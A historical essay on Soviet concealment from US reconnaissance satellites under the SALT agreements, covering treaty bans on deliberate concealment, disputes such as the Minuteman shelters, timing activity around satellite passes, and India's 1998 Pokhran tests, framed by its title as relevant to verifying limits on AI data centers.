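# Soviet concealment from reconnaissance satellites under the SALT agreements, and what it implies for monitoring AI data centers

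## Arms limits checked from space, and Soviet maskirovka

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and led to two sets of agreements, SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979. Neither set allowed one side's inspectors onto the other's territory. Each government checked the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means (NTM). The Soviet armed forces had an old and well-developed practice of hiding things and misleading observers, called maskirovka. American confidence in the agreements therefore depended on photographs of a country that trained its officers to defeat reconnaissance. States would face a similar problem if they had to check an agreement to limit AI training by looking at data centers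 from space.

### What the agreements counted

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, one at its capital and one at a missile field, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts. The Interim Agreement limited launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and for missiles on submarines. The negotiators put off the harder question of missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs).

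SALT II covered MIRVs and heavy bombers. It required the two governments to maintain an agreed count of their weapons in each category in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the private US-Soviet body that handled compliance questions. American analysts would then have an agreed number to compare with satellite photographs. The Senate never ratified the treaty.

The SALT agreements counted missile launchers rather than missiles. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the SCC, explained why to senators in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said that American planning for arms control shifted from the missile to the launcher around 1966 because US sensors could monitor launchers more readily. A missile can be moved by rail and stored in a shed, but the usual ICBM launcher was a silo, a hardened underground shaft that can't be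 moved. A limit on launchers did not cover spare missiles in warehouses, but satellites could be used to check it.

### What a silo complex looks like from above

American analysts recognized the first Soviet silo sites in 1962. CIA (1962) sorted Soviet ICBM sites into three types: a single launch pad with a railway line, a pair of unprotected pads with road access, and a newly identified type that probably had two silos and a control bunker. The agency thought the new type was the first Soviet attempt to harden a site, meaning to protect it against a nearby nuclear explosion.

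The silo is a small part of what a photograph shows. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), where US analysts read the film, described one missile complex in *ICBM Complex, Novosibirsk, USSR* (1964). The complex covered a whole district in a bend of the river Ob, with a support base, a rail-to-road transfer point, and five launch sites. Its roads had wide turns throughout, which long missile-carrying vehicles need. At the two silo sites, the shafts were only 180 feet (55 m) apart.

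Later silos were built singly and spread across the countryside. The complex at Yoshkar-Ola, which NPIC's *Yoshkar-Ola SSM Complex* (1979) describes in detail, had 60 single-silo sites in six groups of ten, each group with one launch-control facility. It covered about 1,225 square nautical miles (4,200 square kilometers). Roads linked every silo to its control facility, the transfer point and the support base, and cables ran between the sites. The base had barracks, mess halls, garages and a railhead where builders stored and handled silo components. The complex required a great deal of construction, most of it ordinary.

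Individual launch sites had recognizable parts. A labeled satellite photograph in CIA's *Launch Site D7 Olovyannaya ICBM Complex, USSR* (1965) shows the silo, the fence line, a support area, several cable ditches and a possible control facility for the group. Transfer points were even more standardized. CIA analysts found one with much the same layout at each of the 24 Soviet ICBM complexes.

Soviet crews also controlled launches from silos, of a type that American analysts labeled IIIX. This complicated the count, because a shaft with a heavy lid might hold either a control center or a missile. CIA's *New Command and Control Silo, Serpukhov, USSR* (1980) mentions an underground passage for personnel between the IIIX silo and a support building, which a missile would not need. Graybeal ranked these silos among the four most important compliance questions that Washington raised under SALT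 I.

The six groups at Yoshkar-Ola each took between 25 and 38 months to build. Throughout that time, American satellites passed over the excavations, roads and stacks of building material.

### From film capsules to electronic pictures

The United States photographed the Soviet interior from U-2 aircraft until Soviet air defenses shot one down on 1 May 1960. Satellites took over within months. *History in Photos* (Grannas and Glover, 2024) dates the first successful flight of Corona, the first US photographic satellite, to 18 August 1960. Corona dropped its exposed film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule in mid-air as it parachuted down. On early missions the film spent about a day in orbit, and transport and processing could then take several more days before an analyst in Washington saw a picture.

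Corona flew until May 1972. According to Space From Space's *Declassified satellite programs*, its ground resolution, the size of the smallest detail an image can show, improved from roughly 40 feet (12 m) to 6 feet (1.8 m). A resolution of 6 feet is enough to find buildings, submarines and large excavations, but often too coarse to show how a weapon works.

Gambit, which first flew in 1963, took detailed photographs of places that Corona had found. It covered a small number of sites at a resolution of about 2 feet (0.6 m), and analysts used the images to estimate, for example, a missile's range. The first version had one film capsule, which limited a mission to about a week, according to Spaceflight Now. An improved version, Gambit-3, flew from 1966 to 1984 and could show features smaller than 2 feet.

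Hexagon, in service from June 1971, came close to doing both jobs. It was 55 feet long and carried two panoramic cameras, and each frame covered a strip of ground 370 nautical miles wide. *Declassified US Spy Satellites Reveal Rare Look* gives its resolution as 2 to 3 feet, and its typical mission as about 124 days with four film capsules. That is about one capsule a month, so a photograph taken just after a capsule was dropped could stay in orbit for weeks, however fast the laboratory worked.

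The KH-11 satellite, also called KENNEN, recorded images electronically instead of on film and sent them to the ground through a relay satellite. The United States launched it on 19 December 1976. According to The Space Review, a picture of central Moscow could reach the Pentagon "within an hour or so". President Carter received a briefing on the system on 21 January 1977, the day after taking office. The satellite's resolution is still secret. Film satellites stayed in use alongside it until the mid-1980s.

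How much the old delays mattered depended on the target. The Space Review notes that officials wanted faster pictures throughout the 1960s, sometimes after crises such as the Six-Day War, when film arrived too late to help. But a month-old photograph of a silo that takes two years to build is still useful. By 1968 US intelligence stated flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complex in the past year, because analysts trusted Corona to have photographed any new one. The 1972 agreements relied on that confidence. Film satellites were well suited to monitoring them, as long as the weapons they limited stayed large, fixed and slow to build.

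### How both sides came to accept satellites

For more than twenty years the two governments had disagreed about inspection. From 1946 the United States insisted that any arms agreement include some right to on-site inspection, and Soviet negotiators usually answered that inspection was an excuse for espionage. At first they said much the same about satellites. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a Rand Corporation analyst, quotes a Soviet writer who in 1960 called collecting intelligence by satellite "unlawful".

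The Soviet position softened early, at least in private. In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could check a nuclear test ban in place of inspectors. Perry traces the phrase "national technical means" to the test-ban diplomacy of those years and credits the Soviet side with the word "technical", "which could mean so little or so much".

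American policy moved more slowly. Some arms control officials argued as early as 1965 that a limit on launchers needed no inspectors. After July 1968 Washington was privately willing to accept an agreement without close inspection, but it kept asking for inspection in public until 1970, when Moscow ruled it out for good. By then the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites. The Space Review quotes an American record of the talks in late 1970, which notes a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability".

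The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement set out the same verification terms in nearly identical words. Each side would check compliance with its own technical means, and would not interfere with the other's means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither text mentions satellites. The omission suited the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the American satellites and wanted no official admission that they existed. In May 1969 the head of NASA had proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite just for checking treaties, but the administration rejected the idea. The vague wording also left unclear where permitted monitoring ended and espionage began. Soviet negotiators said informally that U-2 flights counted as espionage, and the American delegation did not press them to define the boundary.

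The treaties and the satellites soon depended on each other. When the Nixon administration canceled Hexagon in 1969 to save money, the CIA official Roland Inlow pointed out in a series of papers that the American proposals for SALT assumed the United States would have Hexagon's pictures. The White House restored the program. The people who ran the satellites were warier than the negotiators who relied on them, and one NRO officer wrote of the need to "temper the optimism" of the negotiating team.

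Perry reduced that optimism to three assumptions: American sensors could produce conclusive evidence of a violation; the Soviet Union could not hide an expansion of its forces long enough, or well enough, to threaten the strategic balance; and Soviet leaders would make no serious attempt to cheat as long as they believed both of these things. The third assumption depends on the other two, and Perry thought even modest doubt about them could undermine that optimism entirely. Concealment also need not last forever to be worth trying, because a country found out after developing and partly deploying a new weapon may be about as well off as one that is never found out.

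### Maskirovka

Translators usually render *maskirovka* as "camouflage", which is too narrow. *Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989), the US Air Force's English edition of two Soviet texts from the 1970s, uses that translation but defines the term as both hiding troops and installations from enemy reconnaissance and deceiving the enemy about their position, strength and intentions. Pirnie (1985), in the US Army study *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, finds that the Red Army's 1939 regulations used the word for four methods, and reports that the Soviets had kept the same basic definition since then.

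Concealment, which analysts also call denial, is the simplest of the four. It means keeping an observer from seeing something. Before the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945, Soviet troops moved only at night and newly arrived units kept their radio transmitters off. One army put up 18 kilometers of upright screens and 1,515 overhead screens along the roads of its main attack.

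The remaining methods are forms of deception, which leads an observer to believe something false. Simulation, or imitation, means reproducing the telltale signs of a real object. Matsulenko and colleagues describe how army engineers in 1943 made nine dummy anti-aircraft guns from tractor wheels and painted poles, placed them at the edge of a forest and deliberately camouflaged them poorly. German bombers attacked the position six times in one day and dropped 117 bombs.

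A feint is a show of activity by real units. In 1945 Soviet commanders in the Far East had troops prepare for attacks on parts of the front chosen to mislead the enemy, without telling them the work was for show. Such a feint is hard to expose by looking closely, because the men, vehicles and digging are real and only the purpose is false.

Disinformation works through words and documents. Beaumont (1982), in *Maskirovka*, a study for the Pentagon, notes that the *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* lists disinformation as a maskirovka technique. Beaumont's most elaborate example is Operation Scherhorn, which ran from August 1944 to April 1945. Soviet intelligence used a captured German lieutenant colonel to convince the German high command that 2,500 of its soldiers were behind Soviet lines, fighting their way home. The force did not exist, but the Germans sent it supplies, agents and radio operators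 by air.

Soviet doctrine also divided maskirovka by scale, into tactical, operational and strategic, and by who could order it. Units concealed themselves constantly, without special instructions. A unit operating as part of a larger force needed a superior's permission for simulation and feints, since a false target in the wrong place could draw enemy fire onto a neighboring unit. A dummy battery was therefore more likely than a net over a vehicle to be part of a plan, since the net might reflect only habit.

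The wartime stories may be exaggerated. The Soviet authors wrote to teach and to praise, and much of Beaumont's evidence comes from German veterans, who had their own reasons to describe the enemy as uncannily good at hiding. The wartime deceptions also didn't have to last as long as concealment under SALT would. The deception plan in the Far East ran for 25 days, while the fastest silo group at Yoshkar-Ola took 25 months to build and then stayed in place for years.

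Soviet practice kept up with the sensors. The 1976 manual discusses natural cover against thermal and radar detection as well as cameras, and Beaumont describes dummies built to give off heat, light and radio energy. Large features were harder to disguise. During the German assault on Moscow in 1941, Soviet crews altered building facades and the apparent course of streets to disguise bomb damage. The Germans were not fooled, because nobody could move the river or change the basic plan of the city.

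## The treaty rule against deliberate concealment

The SALT negotiators prohibited maskirovka only where it obstructed verification of the agreements, and they made an exception for practices that both countries already followed in 1972. Most of the later complaints about Soviet concealment, and one long-running complaint about American concealment, were about what the prohibition covered.

### What the clauses prohibited

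Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) and the matching Article XII of the ABM Treaty each have three paragraphs. The first requires each government to use its NTM in line with international law.

The second paragraph prohibits interference with the other side's NTM. Interference means acting against the sensor itself, such as by attacking a satellite or blinding it with a laser. The United States briefly suspected Soviet interference in 1975, when American satellites recorded several unexplained events over the Soviet Union. Analysts traced the events to large fires at breaks in gas pipelines, according to the State Department's compliance report of July 1979, reprinted by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

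In the third paragraph, each side agreed "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

The ban covers only deliberate concealment that impedes verification of compliance with the agreement's provisions. A roof that keeps rain off wet concrete may not count as deliberate concealment, and a net that leaves the launchers easy to count may not impede verification. The Interim Agreement did not limit mobile ICBMs, so the Soviet Union could hide the development of one without breaking Article V. The American delegation had withdrawn its proposal to ban mobile ICBMs and stated only that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

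The exemption for current practice narrowed the rule further. Both countries built submarines under cover, and the agreement limited missile launchers on submarines, including those under construction. A covered building hall therefore hid launchers that counted toward the limits, at least until the hull came out, but it stayed legal because it was current practice. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed in a unilateral statement that Article V applied in particular to "fitting out or berthing submarines", which are stages after a hull leaves the hall. The statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

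The agreement also does not list the practices that were current in 1972. Whether a cover counted as new, and could therefore be challenged, depended partly on what each side's satellites had happened to photograph earlier.

### From an intelligence finding to Geneva

An American complaint passed through several committees before any Soviet official heard it. A Defense Department paper describes the steps. The White House aide Connor forwarded the paper in *SALT Compliance* (1976), with a comment from President Ford: "Seems OK to me and may answer responsible critics."

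Intelligence analysts first compared what they had collected with the provisions of the agreements. Only a few officials in each department saw the results. An interagency working group, formed in early 1973, then decided whether the finding raised a real compliance question. Important matters, and those the group disagreed on, went to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that had studied SALT questions since before the talks began. The president alone decided whether to raise a matter with Moscow, and the American representatives followed his instructions on what to say. By 1979 the committees had new names, but the sequence was much the same.

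No written criteria governed the choice. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as US commissioner, told senators that the decisions were ad hoc and probably should be. He thought a complaint had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement and should not be trivial or expose intelligence sources.

Complaints could go through diplomatic channels, but they usually went to the SCC, which the two governments established in December 1972. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner and a deputy from each side, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. Its mandate covered compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a delegation ask about possible concealment, such as a net or a roof, without alleging a violation. The commission spent only a small part of its time on compliance questions and most of it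 on practical rules, such as how to dismantle an old launcher.

The SCC's regulations required its proceedings to be private, and neither side could publish them without both commissioners' consent. Graybeal argued that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. Buchheim thought Soviet officials would tolerate almost any accusation in private, even one that used the word "cheating", but react badly to the same accusation in public.

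The delegations also took privacy seriously in small matters. The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record a meeting that began at eleven at night, after the Soviet delegation received word from Moscow, and a second that ended with champagne after three in the morning. To avoid speculation, the American commissioner proposed telling the press how long the meetings had lasted but not when they were held.

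Keeping the SCC's work private caused problems in the United States. Six congressional committees received any understandings that the SCC reached, but not the minutes of the American working group. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public tends to believe specific charges that get no specific answer. The Defense Department paper conceded that tight control of the facts may have contributed to rumors and false allegations.

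The private record is also weak evidence of which side was hiding more. Buchheim reported that the commission divided its compliance discussions about equally between the two countries because the Soviets insisted. If Soviet activities began to dominate the agenda, Soviet officials would find something for the Americans to defend.

### The complaint of 1974–75

The Soviet Union had hidden parts of its strategic programs since the 1960s, and analysts saw this concealment increase substantially during 1974. It had not prevented the United States from verifying either agreement, but American officials worried about where the increase would lead. They made their first complaint about concealment by putting it on the agenda of a special SCC session in January and February 1975.

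Connor lists the three examples the American delegation gave. Crews were concealing activity at missile test ranges, apparently related to flight tests of a new mobile ICBM. A cover hid equipment at an ABM test range. Shipyards were covering hull sections of missile submarines. The Soviet side replied that none of this violated either agreement, that there was no expanding pattern of concealment, and that American shipyards also used covers extensively.

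In private, senior American officials accepted much of that reply. On 5 March, the National Security Council (1975) looked at photographs of the sites. Ford asked whether one of the covers was a violation. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said it was not, because the Soviet Union had never agreed to forgo mobile missiles. The CIA's Carl Duckett added that similar nets predated SALT I, so Soviet officials could argue that they were not changing their practices. (This defense had a weak point, because testing is not among the four kinds of work that the exemption names.) When the discussion turned to submarines, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, said that Americans also built theirs in sheds.

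Kissinger thought it would be a violation if Soviet forces deployed a missile under netting, as opposed to testing it there. But James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, thought that what the Soviets had already done violated the spirit of the agreement.

In April 1975 analysts concluded that some of the earlier practices had stopped and that concealment no longer appeared to be expanding. The United States closed the discussion and said it would keep watching. Much of the concealment may have continued at its existing level, and the timing does not show that the complaint caused the change. Graybeal later ranked this complaint fifth in importance to US security among the eight American complaints under SALT I.

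### The net over a test silo

In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, where crews were converting the launcher. The complaint about the net had a firmer basis than a trend, because the Interim Agreement barred any significant increase in silo dimensions during modernization. The two delegations had agreed in 1972 to limit any increase to 10 to 15 percent, a change that is hard to measure through a net.

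The United States first raised the net in the SALT II negotiations, where delegates were already discussing concealment. It also argued that covering a silo could impede verification of the existing limit on silo size. Soviet officials replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but they later removed the net.

The United States got the result it wanted, but the two sides did not agree on the principle. They could have had the same argument again if the Soviet Union had put a net over another test silo.

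### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The longest of these disputes was about American covers. Since 1962, crews had put shelters over the silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, to protect construction work from the weather. The early shelters measured 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square meters). Crews later hardened the silos under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters), roughly the area of a tennis court, which kept conditions suitable for curing concrete and welding. Between four and twelve of these larger shelters stood over silos at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks.

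Soviet diplomats objected in 1973, and the Soviet delegation took the matter to the SCC in January 1975. The Americans argued that the shelters were there because of the weather, so any concealment was incidental rather than deliberate. The exemption for current practices was less help because, although small shelters were current practice in 1972, the large design may not have been. The State Department dated the large design's introduction to 1973, after the signing, while the Defense Department paper put it in 1972.

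Kissinger was uneasy about this defense. "If we saw them doing it, all hell would break loose," he told the National Security Council in March 1975. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed having contractors modify the shelters so that the roofs could come off in daylight and good weather. This would cost about $750,000 and leave the silos visible for about twelve hours a day. The deputy secretary of defense, William Clements, suggested offering Soviet officials an on-site inspection, but Kissinger wanted to save that concession for something more important.

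In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. By then the two governments had explicitly confirmed that neither should use shelters over ICBM silos that impede verification. The Soviet side said the smaller shelters still impeded it. In November 1978 it also said in the SALT II talks that its satellites had to distinguish launchers for the single-warhead Minuteman II from launchers for the Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, and that the shelters made this harder. The United States stopped using them in May 1979 but maintained that it had always complied with the agreement.

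Graybeal thought this was the only real and legitimate complaint of the five the Soviet Union had raised. The complaint shows how much the 1972 wording depended on motive. A shelter for curing concrete can look the same from above as one for hiding a larger missile, and only the government that owns the shelter knows its purpose.

### What SALT II and START I added

Article XV of SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, repeats the 1972 paragraphs and the exemption. Several agreed statements accompany the article. One defines deliberate concealment measures as those taken deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which adds little. Another applies the ban to testing, including attempts to hide which missile goes with which launcher. A separate understanding restricts the encoding of missile-test data.

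The Minuteman dispute led to a separate rule that neither side may use shelters over ICBM silos if they impede verification. The rule omits the word "deliberate", so a government could no longer defend a shelter by saying it was protection from the weather. SALT II also had the SCC consider "unintended impeding of verification", a category that the 1972 agreements lacked. The two sides could still have disagreed about whether a particular shelter impeded verification, but they would have been arguing about what satellites could see rather than the owner's intentions.

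All of these rules prohibit concealment, but a few early ones also required governments to leave things in view. Under procedures the SCC completed in June 1974, crews dismantling an old silo had to leave it open for six months before filling it with earth. Shipyards had to dismantle missile submarines in the open and keep the launch-tube hatches open throughout.

START I, the arms reduction treaty of July 1991, extended this idea to weapons in service. When one side asked, the other had to display its road-mobile missile launchers outdoors at a chosen base, with the garage roofs open. A similar duty applied to heavy bombers. A duty to display weapons is easier to enforce than a ban on concealment, because the requesting government can object if the launchers do not appear, without having to prove that a roof was built to hide them.

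### Loose or exact wording

The SALT negotiators did not list the covers and practices they meant to prohibit, and Graybeal told senators in 1979 that this had been smart. The other side can design around an exact limit, whereas general language lets a government challenge a practice that nobody foresaw. Specifying which signals or views the Soviet Union must not block would also have revealed which ones American analysts relied on.

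Schlesinger had drawn the opposite lesson in 1975. At the end of the March meeting he said that in future the United States needed "a greater degree of precision" about what it meant. His immediate concern was missile size. In 1972 the American delegation had failed to get the Soviet Union to agree on a definition of a heavy missile and had issued a unilateral statement instead. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger in volume than its predecessor, without violating the agreement.

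Graybeal's own account of Soviet behavior partly supports Schlesinger. He called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention and said that only the letter counted for the Soviets. A government that reads a treaty this way will give a vague term its narrowest meaning whenever that suits it.

The loose wording made it easy to raise complaints but much harder to settle them. Washington could question nets at test ranges, which a list from 1972 might well have left out, and Moscow could question the Minuteman shelters. The shelter dispute lasted about six years and ended only when the United States gave up the shelters and both sides accepted a specific rule. SALT II kept the general ban alongside that rule, which seems better than having either alone, because the specific rule dealt with a known kind of cover while the general ban still applied to kinds the two sides had not yet seen.

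## Timing activity around satellite passes

If a crew drives a missile launcher into a garage ten minutes before a satellite arrives, there is nothing to photograph. The other government then has nothing to complain about in Geneva, as it would with a net over a silo, which appears in photographs. Moving the launcher takes little effort at the site, but someone has to know when the satellite is coming and whether it carries a camera.

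### Predicting an overpass

A satellite in low orbit has its engine off almost all the time, so its path depends mainly on gravity. Anyone who has measured the orbit can calculate days ahead when the satellite will pass over a given place. The time it takes to go round once, T, depends only on the size of the orbit:

T = 2π √(a³ / μ)

Here a is the average distance from the satellite to the center of the Earth, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². For a satellite at an altitude of 250 km, adding the Earth's radius of 6,378 km gives an a of 6,628 km, so T is about 5,370 seconds, or 89.5 minutes.

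The orbit keeps almost the same orientation in space while the Earth turns beneath it. During one 89.5-minute orbit the Earth turns about 22.4 degrees, so each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 km west of the one before. At 55 degrees north, close to Moscow's latitude, neighboring passes are about 1,430 km apart.

A site then appears in a photograph only if it lies within the camera's swath, the strip of ground the camera covers. Hexagon's swath was 685 km wide, a little under half the distance between passes at Moscow's latitude. Sixteen orbits of 89.5 minutes take a few minutes less than a day, so the next day's strips lie close to the first day's, and a site between two strips could go unphotographed for several days.

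Film cameras also needed daylight. A site passes under the plane of the orbit about twice a day, and one of those crossings is often in the dark. Clouds blocked the view on many of the daylight crossings. In the 1960s there was often no Corona satellite in orbit. According to Space from Space's *Satellite Reconnaissance During the Cold War*, the Air Force launched one about once a month, and each lasted between a day and a little over two weeks.

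All this helped anyone trying to hide something. But because the Americans needed only one good photograph, a crew on the ground had to take precautions for every pass when the sky might be clear.

### General Sozinov's warning scheme

In a secret 1966 article, General V. Sozinov described how Soviet forces could use such predictions. The CIA translated the article and circulated it in August 1974 as *Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country Against Space Reconnaissance*. Sozinov had been chief of staff of the Moscow air defense district, and the article draws on experience there. By 1974 he was chief of the main staff of the national air defense force.

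The article appeared in the secret edition of *Military Thought*, which went to officers down to division commander. Sozinov was writing for colleagues, so the article is better evidence of Soviet intentions than most public statements. But much of it lists what he thought the forces should do, and it covers airfields, radar centers and anti-aircraft missile positions rather than ICBM silos.

The scheme starts with a network that tracks satellites continuously and forecasts their passes several days ahead. Sozinov wanted the command posts of air defense formations (the districts and armies) to get up to three days' notice. Duty officers there would work out the details with plotting boards, globes and maps. Large units (roughly divisions) would get two days' notice, and units (roughly regiments) at least one day's. Each notice would give the points on the ground beneath the satellite's path,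 the date and time, and the satellite's altitude.

During the pass, troops would cover their equipment and limit the movement of people and vehicles. Crews at dummy positions would look busy, and radars not needed for combat duty would stop transmitting. Sozinov also suggested smokescreens for important structures and rear installations, but was wary of using smoke among the troops because it could make fighting harder.

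Two other officers, General I. Katyshkin and Colonel N. Pavlikov, returned to the subject in 1968 in *Ensuring the Concealment of Troop Deployment When Preparing an Offensive Operation*, which the CIA translated in 1976. The paper refers to a system "already set up" for reporting hostile satellite flights centrally. They wanted major installations to practice their response once or twice a month, with measures that included putting back covers that crews had removed for servicing and turning off the main lights at night. The call for drills suggests that the response on the ground was less reliable than the warnings.

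Sozinov was also unsure which satellites carried cameras. He named Samos as the photographic satellite and wrote only that Discoverer satellites might carry cameras. Discoverer was the cover name for the early Corona satellites.

The United States used the same method. The *Washington Post* report *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) called it standard procedure for both governments. When the CIA's ship *Glomar Explorer* tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, its crew waited for Soviet satellites to move out of range before lowering a steel cable into the ship's central well.

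### What timing can hide

Timing works for things that are visible only briefly or that crews can move. A convoy can stop under trees, and technicians can postpone a test or take equipment indoors. They can also close a silo door while a satellite passes, which hides the missile but not the silo. Wilson's sources named the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, and the Backfire bomber as examples of weapons that the Soviet Union could easily move out of view.

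They contrasted these with ICBMs and with submarines in port or under construction, which had to stay where they were. Roads, excavations and finished buildings are also there on every pass. If American satellites had only a 50% chance each month of getting a clear photograph of the fastest-built silo group, at Yoshkar-Ola, and the months were independent, the chance of getting none in its 25 months of construction would be about 3 in 100 million. Long cloudy winters mean the months were not fully independent, but a builder could hardly count on 25 straight months without a clear photograph.

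SALT mostly counted objects that could not easily be hidden each time a satellite passed, such as missile silos. Timing activity around the passes was therefore a much smaller threat to the treaty limits than to American knowledge of new weapons and how they worked.

### Maneuvers and the KH-11

The United States could make a forecast wrong by firing a satellite's engine. Raising a 250 km orbit by 10 km adds about 12 seconds to each circuit. After three days, the longest notice in Sozinov's scheme, the satellite would arrive almost ten minutes late, and its path would cross the equator about 270 km farther west. A crew that had gone back to work on schedule could be photographed. Soviet trackers could measure the new orbit, but they then had much less time to send a correction down the same chain of command.

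Maneuvers use propellant, which limits how often operators can make them. The Indian space official U.R. Rao noted in The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) that constant maneuvering shortens a satellite's life. Adding satellites shortens the gaps between passes without using extra propellant, if the passes are well spread out.

The KH-11 made timing harder in other ways. It sent its pictures by radio and had no film to run out of, so a site had to take precautions for as long as the satellite worked. Analysts could also see a picture the same day and ask for another look before the activity ended. The *Washington Post* article *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say* (Lardner, 1985) reports that a CIA official disclosed at a 1985 trial that the KH-11 had taken useful slanted photographs from as far as 504 miles (811 km) away. A site could be in view even when the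 satellite passed well to one side of it.

At first, though, the KH-11's greatest advantage was that the Soviet Union did not know what it was. Covault (2016), in *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One*, recalls a conversation in early 1977 with General David Jones, then acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Jones said intercepted communications showed that Soviet officials thought the KH-11 was an advanced weather satellite. The Soviets were not closing silo doors or putting new aircraft under cover when it passed, and American analysts were seeing details of Soviet warheads for the first time. Jones was trying to persuade a journalist to hold a story, so he had reason to stress the advantage, but Wilson's sources gave much the same account the following year.

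That advantage ended when William Kampiles, a former CIA watch officer, sold the Soviet Union a copy of the satellite's manual for $3,000. The charge, as Judge Cummings summarized it in the appeals court ruling in *United States v. Kampiles* (1979), was that Kampiles delivered the cover page, table of contents and first section of copy 155 of the "KH-11 System Technical Manual" to a Soviet representative in Athens on 23 February 1978. A court convicted him of espionage that November, and he received a 40-year sentence.

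The Soviet Union learned from the sale that the satellite took photographs. Richard Hineman, the CIA official at the 1985 trial, said the manual also described in detail the system's coverage and picture quality, how soon the pictures arrived, and how quickly the system responded to new assignments. Soviet planners could already find the satellite's path by tracking it, but now they also knew which passes mattered and what the camera could see on them.

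Wilson reported that Soviet forces then began moving some weapons out of view when the KH-11 passed. American officials could not be sure the manual was the only reason. Intelligence professionals called the loss a "disaster", but Carter administration officials thought the United States could still monitor arms agreements.

Later photographs support the administration's view. In 1984, six years after the sale, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published KH-11 pictures of a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier under construction in a Black Sea shipyard. Timing can't hide a ship that takes years to build, but a KH-11 had also photographed something that could have been moved out of sight. This was a new Blackjack bomber, photographed at Ramenskoye airfield, near Moscow, on 25 November 1981. Either the warning system failed that day or nobody thought the aircraft worth hiding.

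### India's nuclear tests in 1998

The best-known later case is India's 1998 nuclear testing at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India exploded three devices underground on 11 May and two more on 13 May. American intelligence gave no warning. Analysts told The Independent that India appeared to have timed its preparations for gaps in American satellite coverage.

Such gaps certainly existed. A week after the first tests, Allen Thomson (1998) posted a table of satellite passes online under the misspelled title *India evaded sypsats?*. Thomson worked from public orbital data for three KH-11-type satellites and two Lacrosse satellites, which use radar and so can see at night and through cloud. (Amateurs had tracked American spy satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars.)

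The five satellites passed over the site 13 to 15 times a day, and on 6 May the passes lasted about three hours in total. They were clustered, usually leaving two gaps a day of three to seven hours each. The first test took place during one of these gaps, 1.75 hours after one satellite had passed and 2.5 hours before the next.

This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Gaps of three hours or more made up about half of the period in Thomson's table, so a test at a random time had about an even chance of falling in one. The table also contradicts a claim in Outlook India's *Cache Of Plutonium* that Indian scientists had found whole days with no American satellite passes.

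The timing of the most sensitive work does not match the gaps between passes well either. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*, engineers sealed the first shaft at 8:30 p.m. on 10 May, then worked on the one for the thermonuclear device until 4 a.m. By Thomson's figures, KH-11-type satellites made five passes in that time. The engineers may have paused for each pass, but darkness and the covers over the shafts probably did more to hide them. The last device did go in during a gap, and the engineers sealed its shaft at 7:30 a.m., more than two hours before the next pass.

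India also had several advantages unrelated to timing. Suman writes in *The Challenge of Sinking Shafts* that army engineers dug the two deep shafts in 1981–82, so India did not have to hide that excavation in 1998. It would have been the hardest part to hide.

Indian officials had also learned what American analysts looked for. In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a test. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian government the pictures as proof. India called off the test. In 1998 crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking places by dawn. They covered the shafts with nets, replanted vegetation over buried cables, and shaped piles of sand to look like dunes. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues.

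Clark adds that India staged preparations for a missile test at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles away, to draw the satellites away. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official American review, gave that story little credence. Sandstorms may also have helped by hiding the site and wiping out tire tracks, according to press reports that Thomson quotes but had not checked against weather records.

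The tests also surprised the United States partly because of how its agencies monitored the site and analyzed the images. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, notes that American agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and collected more pictures than their analysts could read. Many of those analysts did not expect India's new government to test. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the one imagery analyst assigned to the site apparently noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the explosions, but was still waiting for someone to review the finding when India announced the tests.

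## Covers, nets and building under a roof

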